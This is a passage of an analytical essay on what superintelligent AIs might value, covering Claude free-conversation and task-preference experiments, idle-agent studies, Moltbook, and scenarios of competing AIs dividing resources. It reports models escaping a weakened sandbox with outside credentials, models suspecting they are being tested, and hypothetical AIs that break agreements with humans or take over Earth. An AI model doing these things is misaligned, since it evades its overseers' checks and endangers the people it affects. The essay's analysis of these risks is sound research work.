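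If a goal refers to particular individuals, substitutes won't satisfy it. Most parents would not exchange their child for one who was easier to feed and more grateful. One participant in the debate over slight kindness similarly argues that most people would not take their friends apart and rebuild them to their own taste, even if they could. He thinks AIs are more likely to care about people the way people care about dogs, which breeders have reshaped to be prettier and more obedient. The kindness Christiano describes would also rule out substitutes, because it concerns agents who already exist. But rewarding an AI when people approve of its answers doesn't obviously teach it to care which person approves, especially when it talks to millions of strangers.

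An AI that wanted the approval of existing people might change them to get it. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent future suffering, repeats Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. An AI that wanted sincere approval would have to alter people's brains instead.

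### When interest is worse than indifference

People who die because an AI didn't care about them at least stop suffering. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. It considers lifeless machinery the best result to hope for if an AI with the wrong values spreads through space. An AI that wanted as many conscious minds as possible might create astronomical numbers of them without checking or caring whether they were happy. An AI curious about history might repeat millions of years of human and animal suffering in simulations.

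Small errors could matter a great deal at this scale. Suppose an AI created a trillion humanlike minds for every person alive today, and one in a thousand was miserable while the rest were content. The miserable minds would outnumber today's human population by a billion to one. This assumes that artificial minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls such outcomes near misses, because the AI's values are close to human ones but slightly wrong. In one example, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it misunderstands what makes a mind happy and creates minds that suffer from depression or schizophrenia. In another, which he hopes is unrealistic, an error reverses the sign of a perfect description of human values, so the AI produces as much of what people hate as it can.

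He gives an example of a reversed instruction. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email was illegitimate but wrote that it was legitimate, which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. Similarly, an AI that had learned nothing about human values could not get them backwards.

Tomasik therefore thinks research on giving AIs human values might first raise the risk of a near miss and then lower it. He compares this to the Laffer curve, an economic model in which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0 or 100 percent and the most somewhere in between. With no research, an AI would have goals unrelated to people, and with perfect research it would have exactly the right ones. Nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on.

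He is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall. A paperclip maximiser might simulate minds in agony whenever this helped it solve a problem, while an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of torture. His doubt seems reasonable about how badly each mind would suffer, but less reasonable about how many minds there would be, because a paperclip maximiser would create minds only where they were useful and would try to turn most matter into paperclips. An AI obsessed with humanlike minds would use most of its resources to create them.

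The table compares four AIs that have secured their power and have no rivals.

| AI's final goal about people | People alive today | New humanlike minds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably die once they are no longer useful | Only where they help with other goals |
| Slight concern for what existing people want | Probably survive with little power, unless a stronger preference interferes | Few |
| Strong concern for what existing people want | Live well and help shape the future | As many as people choose |
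| As many humanlike reactions as possible | Die, or undergo changes they would refuse | Enormous numbers, some perhaps in misery |

For people alive today, strong and well-directed concern is the best of these, but it might not be best for everyone else. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that an AI that faithfully followed society's present values could preserve and amplify their flaws. For example, if people kept treating animals as they do now, an AI that served them well could spread factory farming to other planets.

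Christiano does not think misaligned AIs cause most of the risk of extreme suffering, or even that they clearly increase it. By contrast, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats such suffering as comparable to extinction in probability and severity. Neither view rests on measured probabilities, so the argument is less useful as an estimate of risk than as a warning against making an AI more interested in people without making sure it is interested in the right way.

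### Whether reflection would remove a fixation

A superintelligence would probably know that its taste for approval was a by-product of training, and might give it up for that reason. Similarly, a smoker may wish they didn't crave cigarettes, and would take a pill that removed the craving. In AI 2027, Agent-4 wonders which of its preferences are its real goals and which are urges it doesn't endorse.

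A smoker may want to quit because cigarettes interfere with other things he cares about, such as his health. An AI whose only strong goal was approval would have little reason to change. As the Center on Long-Term Risk argues, an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so an AI that wanted endless approval would expect the change to be a disaster. It would still want to keep the goal after learning where it came from. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and few want to lose it.

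Reflection might be a greater threat to slight kindness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" to stop making sense to an AI as it thinks harder about them. He compares them to the gods of earlier societies. Modern people stopped thinking that the concept of a god described anything real, without ever deciding to be cruel to the gods. An AI might similarly conclude that its kindness was really about some ideal version of humanity, and lose interest in the people who are alive.

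Greenblatt finds this implausible as a prediction about humans. He thinks most people, however long they reflected, would still want to preserve those who wished to go on living. An AI would also have little reason to drop a slight kindness, since dropping it would free only a billionth of the AI's resources for its other goals. But Habryka's AI changes its view of what kindness requires rather than giving up kindness to save resources, and it could do so even if sparing people took very few resources.

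The same process could change an obsession without ending it. An AI that thought carefully about what it meant by human approval might decide that only free and well-informed approval counted, which would be good for people. It might also decide that approval was just a pattern of signals, and replace the creatures in the offices with a simple circuit. This would not help the people it had already killed, but it would remove the risk that the creatures were suffering. In AI 2027, Agent-4 puts off most of these questions until it has secured its power, when nobody else can influence the answers.

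## What present AI systems turn to when left free

Agent-4 is fictional, but researchers can run real language models without a task and record what they do. In these experiments, Anthropic's Claude models have mostly talked about themselves, while OpenAI's models have given themselves projects.

### Two copies of the same model

For the system card of Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Kyle Fish, who ran such conversations at Anthropic, said in Asterisk's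 *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them followed this course.

The copies used the word "consciousness" about 96 times per conversation, or roughly three times a turn. They used "universe" about 38 times per conversation, and it appeared in 99 percent of conversations. They were talking about spiritual unity rather than galaxies or rockets, so the word count alone could wrongly suggest a fascination with space. None of the top 12 words on Anthropic's list refers specifically to humans or technology. Although the copies are themselves technology, they were much more interested in what they might be experiencing than in how computers work.

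For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations with each of several models and sorted them by main topic.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, especially about its own experience | 50% |

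All four topics concern the models or what they are saying to each other. Anthropic's discussion gives no figures for humans, technology or space.

The shares depend heavily on how someone counts. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, estimates from a chart that consciousness was the main topic in only about 35 percent of Opus 4's conversations, compared with the original 90 to 100 percent. The difference is probably because a conversation can turn to consciousness without making it the main topic. The earlier figure also included talk about the copies' own existence, and the prompts were different.

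The models' behavior in these conversations looks more like an interest that is soon satisfied than an obsession. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 stop whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part began. If they were obsessed with consciousness, they should have used as many turns as they could to discuss it, since extra turns were the closest thing they had to more resources. Later models ran out of things to say in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66 percent of conversations and Opus 4.6 in 57 percent, while Mythos Preview ended 55 percent of its conversations by discussing why it couldn't finish.

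The best evidence for something stronger is that Opus 4 also drifted into this spiritual state when it had other work. In automated safety tests that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, it did so within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. Opus 4.1 still ended 32 percent of its free conversations in that state, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did.

Anthropic also noticed that the models lacked direction without an outside objective. Some pairs invented a small task or question at first, but dropped it within a few turns. A paperclip maximiser would not lack direction, because it would always be trying to make more paperclips. The conversations could not show whether the models would gather resources, because the models could only send each other messages.

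### Why they choose these subjects

Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Claude Opus 4 to talk about spiritual bliss. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie". This gives Claude a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, and the bias accumulates when two copies talk only to each other. If each reply were 10 percent more spiritual than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 replies as it was at the start. This would explain why a subject can dominate free conversations even if a model hardly mentions it to users.

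Anthropic has more direct evidence about where Mythos Preview's talk of uncertainty came from. According to a passage quoted in *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, Anthropic estimated which training examples most influenced an output, and the results often pointed to material about Claude's character, particularly uncertainty over whether the model is conscious. Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, raises the same uncertainty. The model's favourite topic therefore came from its developer, although Anthropic thought the model had come to discuss it excessively.

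The prompt also affects what a model turns to. When a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over, it was confused for about seven turns and then started entertaining itself. In one conversation, it wrote an epic about 11 animals from "Hi-topia" who set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Someone who saw only these conversations might misjudge the model's interests.

### Agents without a task

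Testing a model alone is useful because a conversation partner can divert it. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model had a memory it could write to, a way to message a human operator, and a prompt stating that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Szeider ran each model three times for ten cycles, and the note a model left itself at the end of each cycle started the next.

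In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves a project and worked on it methodically. In four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they philosophised about their own nature. The agents therefore mainly studied themselves in 11 of the 18 runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 studied how ants use chemical trails to find good routes, then designed an algorithm that also marks bad ones. It wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run it, and found four bugs by working through the code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 considered the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

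Szeider sorted the runs by how the agents approached their freedom, not by subject, so he doesn't report what share of them were about humans, technology or space. The ant project was more or less about technology. None of the three runs he describes in detail was mainly about humanity or outer space.

In 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is the most direct evidence here on whether idle models seek resources, but the sample is small. If agents asked for more in 15 percent of runs, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no requests in 18 runs. The agents also had little opportunity to seek resources because they couldn't act in the outside world, though they could have asked the operator for better tools.

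Szeider stresses how consistent some models were, but part of that consistency came from the settings. He ran GPT-5 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model output its most likely next word almost every time, so three similar runs are not very surprising. But xAI's Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its three runs at the same temperature.

His prompt may also have encouraged the agents to think about themselves, because it told them that they "exist in cycles", described their memories and said that all activity had to come from them. The operator also influenced them in conversation. When Opus 4.1 asked the operator about their interaction as a game, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model concluded that scarcity gives things significance. A prompt that described a telescope and a catalogue of stars would probably have produced more astronomy.

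### Choosing between tasks and outcomes

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making a model choose. Anthropic gave Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. After 75 rounds, Anthropic rated the tasks with the Elo system used in chess, in which a task gains points when the model picks it and loses points when it is rejected. Some tasks let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing", and Anthropic used their average rating as a neutral baseline.

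Opus 4 rated 87.2 percent of harmful tasks below the baseline, but only 7.9 percent of tasks with a positive impact. It preferred tasks that let it choose what to do, and slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. It had no consistent preference between topics such as science and the humanities. Its favourite tasks included designing a cheap water filter, writing a philosophical poem and inventing a deep-sea creature.

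The lack of a preference between topics is some evidence against an obsession with technology, although science is a much broader category than technology. The aversion to harm is harder to interpret, because Opus 4 might care what happens to people or might have learned a rule against certain kinds of request. Either would make it refuse to design a deadly virus, but only caring about people would give it a reason to use its own resources to stop somebody else's virus. This experiment did not test whether it would do so.

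*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the method further by fitting a utility function to a model's choices between outcomes. The more reliably a model picks one outcome over another, the further apart their fitted values are. With enough choices, researchers can estimate exchange rates, such as how many computers a model would give up to save a life. The paper argues that language models have coherent values that emerge in training and don't just repeat biases from it. It also analyses how models value later outcomes and whether they seek power.

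Even an accurate exchange rate would not show how a model would divide a large budget. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving 10 lives and having 100 computers. It could value both linearly, with a life always worth 10 computers. It would then save nobody if saving a life took more than 10 times the resources needed to build a computer. But it could also value both logarithmically, with n lives worth 2·ln(n) and m computers worth ln(m). It would then devote two-thirds of any budget to saving lives, regardless of the resources needed to save a life or build a computer.

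Researchers could tell these models apart by asking the AI about larger numbers. The linear model predicts that the AI would value 1,000 lives the same as 10,000 computers, while the logarithmic model predicts a million computers. Researchers would still have to trust that the AI would act on its answers, since it loses nothing by making a hypothetical choice.

Such preferences also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did. It was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helping the user ahead of its own circumstances when it had to choose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi found few surprises in the corresponding part of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

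### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like website where only AI agents may post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, published within weeks of the launch, calls it the largest public society of agents so far. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) includes a copy of the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. If those counts are right, at least about 1.3 million agents had never posted, though some may have commented.

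Agents on Moltbook often write about their tasks, the novelty of being watched and the people they work for, whom they call "my human", according to press reports cited in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). This is the clearest example of present systems choosing to talk about people. But many of these agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, so they mainly have a particular person and that person's errands to talk about, and their posts don't necessarily show an interest in humanity.

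Counting posts by topic would be a poor way to measure what the agents care about. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, so the most common topics may not be the ones agents upvote most. The paper cites another study in which 18.4 percent of posts contained language encouraging some action. That does not establish that the agents were seeking resources, since advice on fixing a bug also encourages action.

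It is also unclear how much of this the agents choose themselves. Operators can decide which model an agent runs on, what instructions it has and whether it joins at all. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* asks whether the agents are really socialising or only performing, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that the site's data may not be valid because the site is new and grew rapidly. A model trained on millions of Reddit threads would probably produce something similar on any site that looked like Reddit.

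### From topics to budgets

None of these results transfers easily to a superintelligence. In the conversations, Anthropic set the number of turns, and discussing consciousness took no computing power away from any other goals the models might have had. Outside such experiments, users and developers decide what a model's computing power is used for, so a model that tends to discuss consciousness when left free will still fix spreadsheets if users ask it to.

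A model that seeks nothing when idle may also behave differently once it has a goal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could pass only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Instrumental convergence would predict a difference between idle and goal-directed models, since an agent with no goal has no use for resources. The restraint of Szeider's agents is therefore only weak evidence about what an agent with a demanding goal would do.

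Training seems to matter more than intelligence for what the models talk about. Sonnet 4 made consciousness its main topic in 72 percent of conversations, but less than a year later Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did so in fewer than 5 percent. If greater intelligence alone drew minds to one subject, successive models should have been converging on it. This flexibility both supports and weakens the hope that training will make AIs slightly kind, because developers can use training to add a concern but can also remove it, perhaps by accident.

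Szeider thinks his agents' behaviour is best explained by their training on human writing. People have written many stories in which a machine wakes up and wonders what it is, and a language model that learns it is an AI with nothing to do could easily continue one. A superintelligence whose later training rewarded results rather than plausible text might lose most of this habit.

A better test for obsession would let a model use real resources. Suppose an agent can use 100 hours of computing as it likes and spends 60 studying humans. If it spends 150 on them when it has 200, it meets both numerical conditions for obsession, because humans get 75 percent of the total and 90 percent of the increase. If it spends only 65, it does not, because they get just 5 percent of the increase. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with different prompts and check that the agent wasn't studying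 humans for some further purpose, for example by giving it the answers and seeing whether it kept studying them.

Indifference needs a different test. The agent would choose between outcomes that differed only in what happened to humans, and would expect no approval, punishment or other consequence for itself from either choice. An indifferent agent would not give up anything to get one outcome rather than the other. Choosing each outcome half the time would not be enough to show indifference, because a confused agent might do that too. Researchers would need to know that the agent understood the outcomes and had clear preferences about other things.

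Such a test could rule out strong concern for humans but not the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for. A billionth of 1,000 hours of computing is less than four thousandths of a second, too little to notice in an agent's behaviour. The test would also require the agent to believe that its choices had real consequences. That is becoming harder to arrange, because Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its publicly available version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

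## Many AI systems with different goals

A test like this examines one agent at a time, but the future might contain thousands of superintelligent AIs that different people built for different purposes. The question of what superintelligent AIs would care about could then mean what most of them want, what those with most of the resources want, or what happens to Earth, and the answers can be quite different.

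Suppose 100 AIs each start with one unit of resources. Ninety-nine of them have goals that one unit fully satisfies, so they keep it and never seek more. The other one doubles its holding 30 times and ends up with about 1.07 billion units, which is more than 99.99999 percent of the total.

After thirty doublings, the growing AI would still be in the solar system. If the 100 AIs began by sharing humanity's present power supply equally, the growing AI would then have more than 1,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but less than a millionth of the Sun's output. It might ruin Earth by building its first factories there. Or it might move into space early and leave Earth to the other 99.

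### Which goals would spread

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber predicts that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. He expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals help AIs multiply and dominate. He says the survivors will define in hindsight which values were good, because "only survivors promote their values".

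If he is right, the goals that developers choose matter less than the goals that make an AI grow. But his argument requires many AIs to coexist long enough to compete. In the same interview, he gives a high chance that within a few decades an AI could go from human level or below to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. A commenter calls this a contradiction, because the first AI to improve that fast might take over before it had any competitors. Another replies that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. If the first commenter is right, selection among goals never starts, and the future depends on whatever goals one AI has.

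In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how selection would affect colonists who spread from star to star. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, that they are free to act on their preferences, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

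Suppose a colony at the very front doubles its resources every ten years and waits until it can launch enough seeds for eight to survive the trip. Another colony could launch 30 years earlier with an eighth as many seeds and still expect one survivor. Its descendants would gain 30 years in every generation and would soon be the only colonists at the front. Hanson shows that the pressure to launch earlier stops only when, on average, one of the seeds an oasis launches survives to settle another. At that point, the colonists at the front put everything they can into the next launch.

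The colonists would also have good reason to build sturdy seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, a seed that is twice as penetrating has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, and doubling its penetration again raises the chance to one in a thousand. They need not love space or engineering to behave this way, because those who behave otherwise fall behind.

Colonists who fall behind do not necessarily die. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. In his model, a wave of colonists could pass through a region and leave some oases like ours unused, because the few stragglers would be hurrying to catch up with the front. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior fairly untouched. In a 1998 message, *Re: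 Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson replied that he doubted it would stay untouched for very long, but that somebody would have to work out a model to see.

Earth would be worse off than a star that colonists merely pass, because the expansion would start here. In the two cases where Hanson could prove a result, colonists should not launch seeds until growth at home has slowed. The AIs most driven to expand might therefore use up much of the solar system before leaving it.

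### Agents that want only to grow

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two problems with competition. In some races, such as arms races, everyone ends up worse off than if they had all slowed down. The participants could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement. The harder problem is that some goals may give the agents that hold them an advantage over others, and those agents would have no reason to make such an agreement.

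Whether goals differ in this way depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for every strategy an AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a misaligned AI that controls 1 percent of the world's resources while humans control the other 99 percent. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, had argued that if humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99 percent. Her argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption.

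Carlsmith suspects that this assumption is false. His main example is a locust-like AI that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, whereas a paperclip maximiser would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips. A paperclip maximiser and an AI that wanted to fill space with happy people could agree not to waste galaxies, but neither could make that deal with the locust-like AI, which likes burning them.

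A locust is obsessed with growth by the definition used here, because growth is its final goal and it uses all its resources to grow. Carlsmith thinks competition may favour agents that value power and growth for their own sake, so competition could produce AIs with an obsession that nobody gave them.

Concern for humans might put an AI at a disadvantage against other AIs. Carlsmith points out that an AI with good values may need to protect frail biological humans, a need that a rival could exploit. It might also refuse to lie, take time to reflect, or use resources to make sure its copies keep its values. A rival that did none of this could grow faster even if it was no more intelligent.

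Carlsmith is not certain that one kind of goal would win. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, so there may be no single scale of competitiveness. Locust-like agents would also need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight other AIs, and perhaps any mind that sophisticated would be conscious. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, at least among locust-like agents. He finds this alarming too, because whoever enforced the limits could become a totalitarian ruler or end all growth and discovery.

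### Why selection might be weak

An AI with almost any goal could behave like a fast coloniser at first and pursue its own goal later. A probe already has to carry an AI and designs for factories, so instructions for what to do after the expansion would add very little to its load. If they slowed a probe travelling at close to the speed of light by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of ten billion light-years.

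The locust has a larger advantage if burning whole galaxies makes its probes noticeably faster. But the reachable universe is finite, so this advantage cannot keep compounding forever. It shrinks as empty galaxies run out, and burning the last one brings no benefit because there are no others left to reach.

Selection also needs many generations. If locusts made up 1 percent of colonists and left 1 percent more descendants per generation than the others, they would take about 460 generations to become half of the population. After two generations, they would still make up only 1.02 percent. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes this point about Hanson's model, in which colonists make short trips and go through many generations. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies involve few generations and use limited resources. However, *Space races* cautions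 that the plan for direct flights was not designed for speed, so competing agents might choose a different plan.

Hanson also treats a race as avoidable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he imagines that some of our descendants might plunder their surroundings as fast as possible while others try to disturb them as little as possible. He thinks the mix will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

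Patience might also affect which goals gain influence. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Convergence and Compromise* that people who care more about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of wealth grows. This could help an AI that wanted people to flourish for billions of years, and it would help a patient paperclip maximiser just as much. If agents divided up the universe soon, savers might not have time to get ahead.

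The least certain part of the case against selection is whether agents could keep what they claimed early. If they could, locusts would get only the galaxies they reached first. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that defenders would have the advantage in space, but he doesn't see how they can be so sure. In a talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro argued that rivals would make themselves so complex that competitors had to waste resources to sense and model them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste on all sides would give rivals a reason to make peace. This seems plausible for AIs that would rather use their resources for something else, but a locust that enjoyed building weapons would not mind the waste.

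AIs might be better than humans at making agreements they can trust. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI could commit itself by handing a task to another AI whose instructions everyone can inspect. It could also promise to cooperate only with AIs that had made the same promise. Binding commitments are also dangerous, because if two AIs each bind themselves to fight unless they get 60 percent of the galaxies, no division can satisfy both, and neither can back down.

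### Dividing Earth and the galaxies

AIs with very different goals may gain the most from an agreement. Forethought describes a deal between a group with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wants.

Suppose one AI cares only that people have a good home in the Milky Way, and assigns that outcome a value of 1. Another AI values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, and assigns a value of 1 to having all of them. The two are equally strong, and the winner of a war between them would get everything.

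| Outcome | Value to the AI that wants only the Milky Way | Value to the AI that wants every galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets half the galaxies | 1 | 0.5 |
| One gets the Milky Way, the other gets the rest | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

Both AIs prefer the last division to a war, even before counting what the war would destroy. The first AI gives up nearly ten billion galaxies compared with an equal split, but it has no use for them. It could ask for something in return, such as help defending Earth.

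The deal could work even if the first AI were much weaker. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning, it would expect only 0.000001 from a war. The second AI would expect 0.999999, which is still less than it would get from the deal. If the deal also required the second AI to delay its expansion by a year to protect Earth's environment, it would lose another part in 5.5 billion. It would still gain from the deal as long as the first AI had more than about a one-in-4.3-billion chance of winning a war.

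But if that chance were zero, the second AI would have no selfish reason to offer anything. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that compromises give more to those with more power, even if that seems unfair. People who had no power and no powerful friends would get nothing from this kind of trade.

Agents with different goals for the same place can sometimes compromise. Tomasik imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent suffering in the wild. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100, so each expects 50 from a fight. The welfarists could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. If the ecologists considered the result 60 percent as good as victory, both sides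 would get 60 for certain.

Two AIs with linear goals have less to gain from compromise. If one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, each values half the galaxies as much as an even chance of getting them all. Compromise would still avoid the destruction of a war, but neither AI has galaxies that the other values more. Some agents would prefer to fight. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half the maximum.

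An agreement could also help if many AIs each cared a little about people. Suppose saving humanity takes one unit of resources, and each of 1,000 AIs values human survival at 0.01 units. No AI would save humanity on its own, but if they all contributed equally, each would give up 0.001 units for something it values ten times as much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes goods like this, which benefit everyone who values them, no matter who provides them. But each AI would prefer that the others contribute, so the 1,000 AIs might let people die even though they all wanted people to live.

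An AI's concern for people could also make them targets of threats. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from a person who cares about them. An AI that cared nothing for humans could similarly threaten to torture them unless a kinder AI gave up some galaxies. Forethought thinks that even a small amount of resources used to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

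### One defender or one hostile neighbour

With many AIs in the world, at least one would probably want to protect people, and at least one would probably want something that required harming them. If each of 100 AIs had an independent 5 percent chance of being a defender, the chance of at least one defender would be 99.4 percent. The same calculation applies to attackers if each AI had a 5 percent chance of being one. A large number of AIs would therefore make it nearly certain that humanity had both defenders and attackers, but it would not determine which would prevail.

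That depends partly on how hard it is to defend resources. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 times as many resources as the defender uses, and the 99 contented AIs in the earlier example devote 1 percent of what they own to defence. The AI that doubled its holding 30 times would have to use 990 units to defeat them. It could easily spare that, which is less than a millionth of what it has, but it would gain fewer than 99 units, so it would leave them alone if it only wanted more resources.

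Weak owners can therefore be safe from a vastly stronger neighbour, as long as attacking them uses more resources than it yields. They would not be safe from a neighbour that wanted Earth in particular, or that feared they might build a dangerous rival. They would also be vulnerable if attacking took fewer resources than defending.

People are unusually hard to defend. An AI can keep copies of itself in many places, while humans need clean air, harvests and a tolerable climate, and an engineered disease could kill them without damaging any buildings. A neighbouring AI could also harm them without attacking, because its factories could overheat the planet even if a defender guarded every city. Humans would therefore need protection from weapons and rules about pollution that someone enforces.

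The contented AIs might have a selfish reason to do this, since an AI that took Earth could take their property next. But they would have to act quickly. After seven doublings, the growing AI would have 128 units, and the other 99 AIs would have 99 units in total. If it doubled its holding every month, they would be stronger for little more than half a year.

The AIs would also have to count humans as owners. In the 1880s, European governments recognised one another's claims in Africa while mostly ignoring those of the people who already lived there. AIs could similarly respect one another's property and treat Earth as unclaimed. Property rights would protect humans more reliably if the AIs relied on the same system among themselves, because taking human property would then weaken everyone's claims.

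A defender would also have to keep up with its rivals. Going from the power humanity controls today to the power of all the stars within reach would take about 115 doublings. If protecting people made a defender grow 1 percent less with each doubling, it would end up with about a third as much power as an equally strong AI that ignored them. If it grew 10 percent less, it would end up with less than a hundred-thousandth as much. The burden would probably be heaviest at the start, when people need a large share of the available power, and fall to almost nothing once the defender had a whole star. A defender that survived the first few dozen doublings could then protect people easily, though it might be unable to protect anyone if it had fallen far behind its rivals by then.

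### Separate territories and negotiated settlements

Humans and AIs could avoid relying on a defender by taking separate territories. Humans might keep Earth, the solar system or the Milky Way, and the AIs would take the rest. Tomasik thinks dividing up the universe would be easiest before the first probes leave. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light-years across, so sending representatives to a meeting at its centre and reporting back could take 110 million years. Inspectors would help little, because a distant galaxy that had broken its promises could destroy them. He suggests the parties could instead agree on a mixture of their goals for every probe to carry, so that nobody could cheat by colonising more than their share.

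An early deal might also be easier to reach because the parties would want less. Forethought points out that people who bargain now might be satisfied with things they can soon have enough of. Once they are very rich and have those things, they may want only things they can never have enough of, which are much harder to share.

The main objection is that Earth would matter most to AIs at the beginning, when all their mines, power stations and factories would be here, alongside people who needed the same land and energy. An AI that owned nothing outside Earth would have to give up nearly everything or slow its growth while it moved elsewhere.

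A negotiated settlement has the same problem. An AI that was sure to win a war would offer people no more than it would lose by fighting. Suppose it would lose 0.01 percent of its resources. Once it owned 20 billion galaxies, it would offer up to two million of them, which would make people unimaginably rich. If it owned only humanity's present power supply, it would offer up to two gigawatts. Human bodies alone need 800 gigawatts, so nearly everyone would starve.

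The strength of this objection depends on whether the AI has rivals. A patient AI with no rivals could slow down for people's sake and lose almost nothing, but if a rival kept growing, it could lose much of its eventual share in a month. Separate territories would therefore be much easier to arrange if all the AIs paused or moved their industry into space at the same time.

Humans could also accept less at first in return for more later. They might live in shelters for a few decades and then get back a restored Earth and a few galaxies. This would suit a patient AI, but people would need a way to make it keep its promise, because a war against them would take a smaller share of its resources as it grew stronger. If that share would fall from a tenth today to a millionth in ten years, a selfish AI would have a strong reason to sign a generous agreement now and break it then.

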